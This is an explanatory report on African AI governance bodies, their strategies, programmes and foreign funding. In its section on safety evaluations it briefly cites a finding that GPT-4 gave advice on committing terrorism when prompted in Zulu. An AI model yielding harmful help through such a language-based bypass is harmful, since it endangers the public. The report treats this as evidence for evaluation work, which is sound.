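# African AI governance organisations: their work on safety, capacity and social impact

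## What are African AI governance organisations, and what do they work on?

African AI governance organisations are bodies led from Africa that try to shape how companies, states and individuals build and use artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer this. Some of the organisations belong to governments, and others are university research centres, training programmes or civil society groups.

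These organisations start from a weak position. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes Africa as largely a consumer of the most advanced AI systems rather than a producer, so African regulators mostly deal with products that companies elsewhere designed, trained and tested. Iluobe and Selvan also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with national AI strategies, and found that governments were keen on AI's economic promise but much less attentive to its dangers. That seems to leave much of the continent's safety work to universities and non-profit groups.

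### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse images, while a narrower system does one job. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in roughly this sense in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes leading specialised models and the agents and robots that run on frontier models, and it sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Under both definitions, the frontier moves as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 has since fallen behind it, though millions of people may still use it. Less advanced AI can also cause harm. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, report that activists in Zimbabwe fear the misuse of facial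 recognition cameras in Bulawayo, and such cameras can run on much older technology.

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, though organisations disagree about which harms it covers. AI security is a narrower term, which Segun and colleagues use for protecting models, data and infrastructure against deliberate attack and for using AI in cyber-defence.

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or does behave in ways that could lead to harm. An evaluator might check whether a model is able to help a novice build a weapon, or send it ordinary requests and count the bad answers to see how it behaves in practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the usual steps. Evaluators define what they want to learn, choose a suitable benchmark (a standard set of tasks), generate the model's outputs under recorded settings,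 and score those outputs against stated criteria. Choices at each step affect the result, including the choice of language. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote to it in Zulu, which an evaluator testing only in English could have missed.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and advises government. Segun and colleagues trace these institutes to an international summit in 2023, after which the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each set one up. Several later replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. As of August 2025, Segun and colleagues knew of no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa.

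### What makes an organisation African-led

Whether an organisation counts as African depends on where it is based, who directs it, and who sets its agenda. Anyone can look up the first two, but it is harder to trace who sets the agenda, because a funder can usually shape it without giving orders, by choosing which proposals to fund.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in September 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund it through their joint programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the programme's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to focus on policy and governance.

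The hub easily meets the criteria for location and direction. The university's AI Initiative runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Jonathan Shock of the university and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive, lead the hub.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security says in *About the Hub* that its mission is to develop safety frameworks suited to local conditions, strengthen institutions that detect and reduce harm, and give African views a part in shaping international policy. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* lists almost the same goals and adds work with local communities. The similarity could mean that the funders backed an African plan, or that the applicants wrote what the funders wanted to read.

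The order of events suggests that the hub grew out of an African plan. In August 2025, before the hub opened, Segun and colleagues published a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety, with Shock and Adams among its 25 authors. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes the hub as the step that followed that paper. But the author list also includes a member of IDRC, so the Canadian funder contributed to the thinking from an early stage. Shock's stated priorities suggest some independence from the international mainstream. At the launch, he said that much global safety work had concentrated on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and called for urgent study of election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*).

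On balance, the hub is African-led. Its funders seem more like partners in its agenda than the people who set it, although the hub will need other money to continue that work after their grant ends. A stricter definition that required African funding would exclude too many organisations. AI4D's *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States* records that AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, carries out an AI project with IDRC money, and few people would call the African Union foreign-led.

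A programme can also concern Africa without being African-led. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which the British government announced alongside the hub, will fund studies of which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. IDRC, FCDO, the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel and Google's charitable arm finance it. African researchers may well do some of the work and benefit from it, but the alliance grew out of a collaboration among funders.

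### Four kinds of organisation

Intergovernmental and state bodies have formal authority or speak for governments that have it. Smart Africa is an alliance of 40 African countries that works with companies and other partners on digital development. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, it grew from a 2013 summit in Kigali, Rwanda, where seven countries adopted its founding manifesto. It has since started the Africa AI Council, which aims to coordinate AI strategies across the continent.

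Research centres produce evidence and advise rule-makers, but have no power to make rules themselves. The Global Center on AI Governance, with a team of 13, compiles the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which compares how countries govern AI. The Center recruited more than 150 researchers around the world for the second edition, and they gathered over 100,000 data points.

AI safety training programmes try to increase the number of people who can do the work. AI Safety South Africa has hosted introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a donation appeal. In 2026, AI Safety South Africa also held the fellowship's closing event in Cape Town. The fellowship pairs new researchers with experienced mentors to study topics such as how several AI systems behave when they interact.

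Civil society groups work outside government and business, and usually advocate for what they see as the public interest. One example is the African Centre for Technology Studies, which Bengio and colleagues list among the civil society organisations that reviewed their report on AI risk before publication. The list also includes research institutes such as RAND, which shows how loosely people use the category.

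The four kinds overlap. The Global Center is a research centre, but it also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a civil society initiative of fifteen organisations from several continents. Shock directs the university's AI Initiative, co-leads the hub and is listed as a university affiliate of the Cooperative AI fellowship. Counting organisations therefore overstates the number of separate viewpoints, at least in Cape Town.

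### Safety, capacity and social impact

These organisations work on safety, capacity and social impact. Safety work involves identifying harms and ways to prevent them. In 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Access ran the Africa AI Safety Prize, with the Cape Town hub as one of its partners. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* invited entries on how communities can monitor the harm AI does to them and how to evaluate systems under the conditions in which Africans will use them. The prizes totalled $10,000. That can encourage ideas and prototypes, but it would not fund a sustained testing programme.

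Capacity means the trained people, institutions, data, money and computing power that a country needs to build, test or regulate AI. For safety, Wiaterek and colleagues also count evidence on local effects, platforms for running evaluations, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Organisations most often start by teaching. The Global Center planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and raised the intake to more than 1,000 when applications exceeded the places. That figure counts registrations, so it measures demand better than learning.

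Social impact covers AI's effects on rights, work, elections, languages, public services and the environment. To study these effects, researchers first need to know what people understand about AI, so the Global Center added questions on it to the South African Social Attitudes Survey, a nationally representative survey of people aged 16 and over. From 3,095 interviews, it found that about two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what the term "AI" refers to. A public poll on AI regulation will therefore collect many answers from people who are unsure what the regulation would cover.

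A single project can do all three kinds of work. The UCT AI Initiative's *Google grant boosts UCT's AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* lists the hub's master's fellowship for 2026 to 2028, in which students map AI-related harms and gaps in governance. The fellowship trains researchers, documents effects on society, and should supply material for a framework that others can use to prevent harm.

### The international forums

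African organisations also try to influence a few international forums, most of them new. The best known are the AI summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was on the safety of frontier AI. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science links government bodies that work on methods for testing AI. The American member founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego. Kenya is the only African country among its ten members.

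The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have nominated experts to its advisory panel.

The United Nations has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created it by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The panel publishes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

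The same resolution established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum on the subject, which is open to all states. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, published by Research ICT Africa, argues that its influence lies in setting the international agenda and building shared expectations of how states should behave. Every African government can attend its discussions of principles, but Kenya is the only African member of the network that works out how to test AI models.

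### A short chronology

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 2024: The African Union adopts its Continental AI Strategy, which *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) describes as a framework for responsible AI development and use across the region.
- April 2025: The first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali, endorses the Africa AI Council.
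- 28 September 2025: The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launch the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security.
- 6 and 7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

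## What have African governments and the African Union set up?

The African Union (AU) has adopted a continental AI strategy, more than a dozen of its member states have written national ones, and Smart Africa has created a council to coordinate them. So far these are mostly plans and committees, and the plans focus much more on economic growth than on preventing harm.

### The Continental AI Strategy

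The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers 2025 to 2030 and has fifteen areas of action. The AU's Executive Council adopted it in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. By a rough count, four of the areas are mainly about preventing harm: regulation, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety. Most of the others concern the use of AI in government, farming, health and business, or the skills, data, computing power and money needed for it.

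The AU asks each member state to write a national AI strategy, declare AI a national priority, train and retain specialists, support start-ups, and raise money at home. It also asks for rules on the safety and security problems of advanced AI systems. It advises governments to start with existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and cybersecurity, and check whether amendments would cover harms from AI. They should then look for gaps, such as missing protections for gig workers or missing standards for government purchases of AI. This order suits states with few specialists, because an existing data protection authority can act sooner than a new regulator.

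The proposals on oversight are more ambitious. The AU wants independent national institutions that monitor the use of AI, enforce standards and give people a way to seek redress. It also wants each country to have a public register that lists the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems with significant effects on African societies. The board would probably have little power over frontier AI companies, which train their models elsewhere and would have no obvious reason to apply.

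The section on safety begins by defining a safe and secure system narrowly, as one that unauthorised people cannot get into, that does not leak data, and whose operators quickly find and isolate any breach. This is closer to what Segun and colleagues call AI security, and a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice could meet the definition. The AU's list of threats is much wider, and includes fraud, illegal surveillance, fake media that erode trust in government, and generative AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. The AU also describes how military AI could bring two sides closer to war if a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its guard, and the other responds. To study such risks, it proposes an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and an annual conference.

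The strategy does not bind member states. The AU leaves it to them to turn the recommendations into national policy and evaluate their own progress, and it sets no penalty for those that do not adopt the recommendations. Akana and King’ori, in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, describe it as a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules. A treaty would have been stronger but much slower. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it came into force only in June 2023. Nine years is a long time in AI, so a non-binding document was probably the better choice.

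### Progress by late 2026

The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on groundwork: national strategies, governance frameworks, fundraising, an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. It is too early to judge the strategy by its effects on farms or hospitals, but the groundwork should be nearly complete.

The AU counted six countries with stand-alone national AI strategies in mid-2024. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, lists 17 as of April 2026 in its case study *AI governance in Africa*, although that count includes Lesotho, which the study also describes as still developing its strategy. That leaves roughly 38 of the AU's 55 members without one.

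The rise from six to 17 exaggerates the AU's influence. By the OECD's dates, only Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria adopted their first strategies in 2025 or later. Several of the others, including Ghana and Tunisia, had theirs before the continental strategy existed, but the AU did not count them. The total also depends on what qualifies as a strategy. Iluobe and Selvan include a policy framework from Morocco, which is not on the OECD's list.

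Governments were preparing more documents in late 2026. Gabonese officials and development partners had reviewed a draft strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Ministers of the East African Community, a regional bloc, were considering a draft common strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). South Africa, which has some of the continent's best-known AI research groups, still had only a policy framework.

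It is harder to find out what governments have done with their strategies. Kenya has at least published a roadmap for implementing its strategy. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reports that the government aims to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027 and, having connected all 47 counties, to extend the network to 1,450 sub-counties. It also plans data centres, and computing platforms and datasets for training local models. These targets are specific enough for outsiders to check, but they concern infrastructure, not safety.

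Officials from 12 African countries discussed the obstacles at a workshop that the OECD helped to organise in Nairobi in March 2026. In most countries, ministries were only beginning to settle who was responsible for what, how they would coordinate, and how they would monitor results. Most countries had regulators with relevant powers, but few of these regulators had the technical skill to assess risks specific to AI. Projects also tended to lack stable funding and staff after the pilot phase.

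The AU has an Advisory Group on AI, whose chair, Samson Itodo, briefed the AU Peace and Security Council (2026), which deals with conflicts on the continent. At that meeting, on 16 April 2026, the council adopted a communiqué on AI, peace and security (Digital Policy Alert, *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AU Commission also helped to convene a school on internet governance in Accra in October and November 2026. AI dominated the discussions, according to APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, and the participants included judges, members of parliament, regulators and journalists from at least a dozen countries.

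In February 2026 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. The African Union (2026) presented the agreement as a step towards "sovereign AI". Sovereignty usually means depending less on foreign technology companies, and it is not obvious how an agreement with one of the largest would achieve that, though help from a company with Google's resources may well be worth having.

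The AU said in April 2025 that it was supporting member states through a five-year implementation plan (Future Media News, 2025). It does not appear to have published a progress report since, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether work has begun on the strategy's ethics board, safety centre or promised online dashboard.

### Smart Africa and the Africa AI Council

Smart Africa is separate from the AU but closely connected to it. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs its board. By November 2025, the board included 42 African heads of state, the AU's commissioner for energy and infrastructure, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency, and representatives of companies and development partners.

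The Africa AI Council took most of 2025 to set up. Smart Africa announced the idea in February. Its steering committee approved the Council in Kigali on 3 April, during the week of the first Global AI Summit on Africa (Njoya, 2025, *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*). Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which promotes the use of AI in government, hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum.

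The Centre also worked with Qhala, a company that assesses social impact, to help Smart Africa set up the Council's secretariat. Qhala raised start-up money for the Council's strategic plan from the Gates Foundation, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. Wiaterek and colleagues name the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, as another partner. They wrote in May 2025 that the Council had no public agenda, and they expected it to focus on building an AI industry and avoid calling for heavy regulation.

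That forecast has proved fairly accurate. Smart Africa named the Council's 15 members in November 2025, after more than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the Council's mandate is to make recommendations, so it cannot regulate anyone. Its six themes are infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not among them, although the governance group could take it up.

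Seven of the Council's members are ministers responsible for technology, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include executives of Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, and the Africa director of the Gates Foundation. They also include Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who work on technology for African languages and data science. None of the eight represents an organisation that works mainly on AI safety. The Council wants to attract investment, which is a good reason to invite large companies, but Google and Microsoft also sell AI systems that African governments may need to regulate. Smart Africa should at least publish how the Council handles such conflicts of interest.

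The Council first met in person in March 2026, alongside a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026) describes progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships only in general terms. By December 2026 the Council had a working group for each of its six themes. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to support these groups. The Collective will bring officials, researchers and company leaders together for short projects, each on a single question from one of the groups. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no dates for this work and no method for choosing participants.

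Twenty months after Kigali, the Council has members, working groups and a support network, but it does not appear to have published any recommendations. Its role also overlaps with the African Union's. The Council is supposed to coordinate AI policy across the continent, but the AU gives its own Commission a coordinating role and now has its own advisory group. Governments looking for continental advice on AI therefore have at least two bodies to consult. The AU Commission helped to select the Council's members, which may limit friction between them.

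The Kigali summit's closing declaration also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. The $60 billion was a target, not money that donors had already committed. It is unclear what has happened to the fund since. Smart Africa's announcement of the Council's members, seven months later, does not mention it, and neither does Africapreneurs' account of the Collective, even though investment is one of the Council's themes. It would be unwise to count the $60 billion as available for African AI until someone reports actual payments.

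### How much attention governments pay to safety

The fullest evidence on governments' priorities comes from a July 2026 study by Iluobe and Selvan. It covers 35 speeches and statements from the AU and ten states (Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia). They also read strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries, according to their methods section and results table, though they give the number as twelve in their introduction.

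Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and coded it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too mixed in length, language and type for software that sorts texts by topic. They rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They also sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development champions" talk mainly about growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambitious development goals with a serious discussion of risk.

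All thirteen national strategies, and the AU's, received a high rating for development. The ratings for safety varied much more:

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
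| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low | Development champion |

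Ethiopia has the widest gap between its strategy and its speeches. In 2026 its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI", presumably meaning that Ethiopia had more to fear from falling behind. Specialists may draft a careful strategy while political leaders talk about what they think will inspire voters and investors. If so, the speeches are probably the better guide to what a government will fund.

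Governments that discussed safety mostly meant what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate safety, which covers near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, privacy violations and job losses. Nigeria's strategy, for example, includes a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Governments offered much less on structural safety, which covers longer-term risks such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and the loss of human oversight.

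Iluobe and Selvan are right that structural risks receive little attention, but their own evidence contradicts the claim in their conclusion that these risks seem to receive none at all. Kenya's strategy treats the power of technology platforms, a structural risk by their definition, as a governance problem. The AU's strategy contains a warning that AI from outside Africa could undermine national sovereignty, and its recommendations include a role for the AU Commission in global debates about existential risk.

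The study has other limits, most of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. It covers thirty-five documents from eleven governments and institutions, about three each, so a single speech could change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of language and translation problems. They coded the documents themselves and report no check on whether other readers would reach the same ratings. The depth rating is also not very informative, since every strategy except Mauritania's got the same score.

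The study's main limitation is that it assesses only what the strategies say. Governments tend to promise more in a strategy than they can deliver, so a "high" for safety in Nigeria is no evidence that Nigerian regulators can test an AI system. The sample also leaves out most of the continent. Iluobe and Selvan expect that governments without a strategy pay even less attention to safety, which seems likely, but they did not study those governments.

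### Can poor states afford to attend to safety?

Iluobe and Selvan's main explanation is that governments want to catch up with richer countries. Many African leaders hope that AI will let them skip stages of development, as countries did when they adopted mobile phones without building extensive landline networks. Once officials think of AI mainly as an opportunity, safety can look like an obstacle. Near-term harms still get some attention because they have identifiable victims, fit existing laws, and sometimes hurt politicians directly, as deepfakes do.

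The wish to catch up plausibly explains why every strategy emphasises development. All thirteen governments share that wish, however, so it cannot explain why Morocco scored high on safety and Egypt low. Poverty does not explain the differences either, since Ethiopia and Rwanda are much poorer than Egypt but their strategies received better safety ratings. The study has no comparison group from outside Africa, and Iluobe and Selvan accept that governments elsewhere also put adoption before governance. Their explanation of why near-term harms get more attention than structural ones seems stronger, because it does not depend on anything specific to Africa.

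Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. The Google agreement and the membership of the Africa AI Council show that these companies have access to policymakers, but not that they used it to get governments to give safety a lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan give no African case in which a company did so.

Others think governments are right to put safety second. They see AI safety as something of a luxury, and think a state whose hospitals lack power should use its money and its few skilled officials for electricity and health first. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu went further in 2025, saying that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks common access to electricity. His argument would rule out spending on AI adoption as well as on AI safety, so it offers little support to the governments in the study,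 which are already promoting AI.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that the harms are already occurring. Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. They also argue that there is little real trade-off between safety and opportunity. The OECD takes a similar view of regulation and innovation, arguing that predictable rules reduce uncertainty for companies and that a lack of rules can undermine public trust. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu add that African countries are more exposed to AI's harms and have less infrastructure and influence to respond with.

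These replies show that safety matters, but not that it matters more than electricity. A harm can be real and present yet smaller than the harm from a clinic without electricity. Neither side compares what a government would achieve by spending the same money on safety or on power, and without that comparison nobody can call the trade-off artificial in general. It is real for skilled staff, since an engineer who audits algorithms is not available to plan a power grid.

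Whether an African government should spend money on AI safety probably depends on the kind of work. A national laboratory for testing frontier models would be expensive, and few African states could justify funding one ahead of basic services. Spending on structural risks would also be a poor use of a single government's budget because, as Iluobe and Selvan argue, no country can manage those risks alone. Sending informed officials to international meetings costs far less, and Wiaterek and colleagues recommend such engagement as cheap and potentially very rewarding.

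The case for putting electricity first is weakest where a government is already buying AI. If a health ministry pays for a diagnostic tool, the cost includes checking that the tool works on its own patients, just as the cost of connecting a village to the grid includes testing the wiring. This fits the OECD's advice that governments can rely on existing regulators and laws, and keep the strictest checks for uses such as health care, justice and biometric identification. A state that cannot afford even this should probably delay buying AI for those uses.

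## Which independent organisations exist, and who pays for them?

A few organisations outside government produce most of the published work on AI governance and safety in Africa, and the best known are in South Africa and Kenya. Most of their money comes from abroad. Some is development aid, mainly from Canada and Britain, and some comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. The organisations are independent of African governments, but their independence from their funders is less clear.

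### South African research centres

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance in early 2024. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives its mission as reducing the global inequalities that AI makes worse. Its best-known product is GIRAI, whose first edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed the Center to assess how prepared nine southern and eastern African countries were to use AI ethically, and the Center had completed four of these assessments by the time of the report.

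The 13 staff of the Global Center on AI Governance produced more than 45 publications in the year to February 2026, many of them short articles. The Center counted 97 independent sources that cited its work. It also runs the secretariat of a network of officials from five African countries, India and Indonesia, which gives it regular contact with the people who write AI policy.

Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, is much older. It began in the early 2000s as a network of researchers who studied access to telephones and the internet, and IDRC was among its first funders. Its AI work is still concerned with inequality. Its *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) introduces a trade and human rights lawyer and a criminologist who studies police forensic laboratories, neither of whom specialises in frontier AI. But the think tank also takes part in the safety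 debate. Its *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports researcher Scott Timcke's proposals for governments, security agencies and other responders to coordinate across the continent.

The Cape Town hub is too new to have much output to judge. The UCT AI Initiative's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes the hub's courses and workshops as planned, and lists places for 15 honours students (in their fourth year of university), four master's students and one doctoral student. In one project already under way, researchers are meeting community organisations to build a register of the harms that AI does to women and girls, and to find gaps in the policies that should address those harms.

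### Programmes on catastrophic risk

The ILINA Program, in Kenya, recruits recent African graduates and trains them to do research on AI safety. Its coordinator is Cecil Abungu, who is also a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. ILINA's main products are research papers and the people it trains. ILINA appealed on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, for money to pay each junior fellow $12,000. It said it had helped Africans find work at leading AI governance organisations, but did not say how many.

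AI Safety South Africa does similar work in Cape Town. Its founder, Leo Hyams, describes it in a profile for donors, *Leo Hyams*, as focused on "global catastrophic risk from advanced AI". The organisation is small. Its 2025 appeal for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship lists three people on the operations team, including Hyams. The fellowship was its main programme in 2026, but the organisation also does technical research. According to Manifund, Hyams was lead author of a 2025 workshop paper on long tasks and led a team that completed four paid assignments for Britain's AISI.

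The Cape Institute for Safe AI may be a new name for AI Safety South Africa. Its donation page describes much the same purpose, training people in southern Africa to prepare for AI risk.

### Policy groups and newcomers

Lawyers Hub, in Nairobi, came to AI policy from legal technology. It organises the Africa Law Tech Festival, which brings together lawyers, regulators and companies. Nairobi also has CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University. CIPIT's *DPGSK Conference and Research Day* (2026) lists an AI policy fellowship for officials and a biennial conference on the state of AI in Africa.

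CIPESA, a digital rights group in Uganda, comments on draft rules. When Kenya published draft guidance on AI, CIPESA (2026) pointed out that the table of high-risk uses left out systems for politics and elections. It asked Kenya to add the targeting of individual voters and AI-generated political media to the table before the 2027 general election. Such comments attract less attention than white papers, but they may do more to change what companies must do, because the government can add a specific suggestion directly to the text.

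Several newer groups mainly train beginners. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa* reports that the group relies on volunteers and taught 40 learners from six countries, 22 of whom finished. Some learners proposed promising projects, but the group lacked the money and staff to take them further. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* describes a leadership team of six and a plan to start a network of safety groups across the continent. AI Safety Zambia began in 2026 and still listed its research posts, policy roles and testing contracts as "coming soon". The Centre for AI Security and Access, which ran the Africa AI Safety Prize, is much better funded than these three appear to be.

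All these organisations work mainly in English. North Africa and French-speaking Africa have AI governance bodies too, often at universities. The American University in Cairo hosts an observatory on responsible AI for the Middle East and North Africa, with support from IDRC. In Morocco, Mohammed VI Polytechnic University runs AI Movement, a research centre affiliated with UNESCO. AI4D also supports CITADEL, a French-speaking AI research centre in Burkina Faso. These bodies seem to work more on ethics and development than on the risks of frontier AI, and they rarely feature in the English-language safety debate.

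### Development aid

Aid comes mainly through AI4D, which describes its mission as improving the quality of life in Africa and beyond through research, responsible innovation and support for talent. Safety is a recent addition to this development programme. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government announced that it and its partners, including Canada and the Gates Foundation, would spend £80 million on AI for development, beginning in Africa. Only a small part of such funding goes to governance, since the programme also pays for work on health, farming, education and languages.

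The Global Center relies heavily on AI4D. IDRC and FCDO fund all three of its largest projects: the index, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and its share of the Cape Town hub. The Center calls the hub's funding a "multi-year grant" but gives no amount. IDRC's announcement of the hub does not give one either, although it says the AI Evidence Alliance will receive more than 5 million Canadian dollars.

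The Center's other funders are the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ, and South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation. The department is the only African funder on the list. Its contribution may be small, but it is an important precedent for African governments paying independent organisations to study AI governance.

Donors can also cut aid for reasons unrelated to AI. Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, so even a successful hub cannot count on a second British grant.

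### Philanthropy

The second stream of money comes from donors who worry about global catastrophes. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some also accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks. They disclose more than the aid agencies about individual grants:

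| Recipient | Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Jaan Tallinn | $369,000 | General support |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | Jaan Tallinn | $325,000 | General support |
| Cecil Abungu | Open Philanthropy | $294,000 | Research fellowship |
| AI Safety South Africa | Britain's AISI | $134,000 | Research on AI evaluation |
| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support |
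| Cooperative AI fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 (pledge) | Fellowship costs |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | Fellowship costs |

These sums total about $1.37 million, including $134,000 from the British government. The table is incomplete. For example, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as another supporter of the fellowship but gives no amount. Even so, the total suggests that philanthropists concerned with catastrophic risk have spent modestly in Africa. It would pay for roughly 67 places on the fellowship, which cost about $20,500 per person.

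Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how useful it would be to give each applicant more money. Software turned their estimates into recommendations, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that Tallinn might not complete every grant, although ILINA had already been awarded $210,000 in advance. ILINA and the Centre for AI Security and Access together account for 2% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, was due to get almost three times their combined amount.

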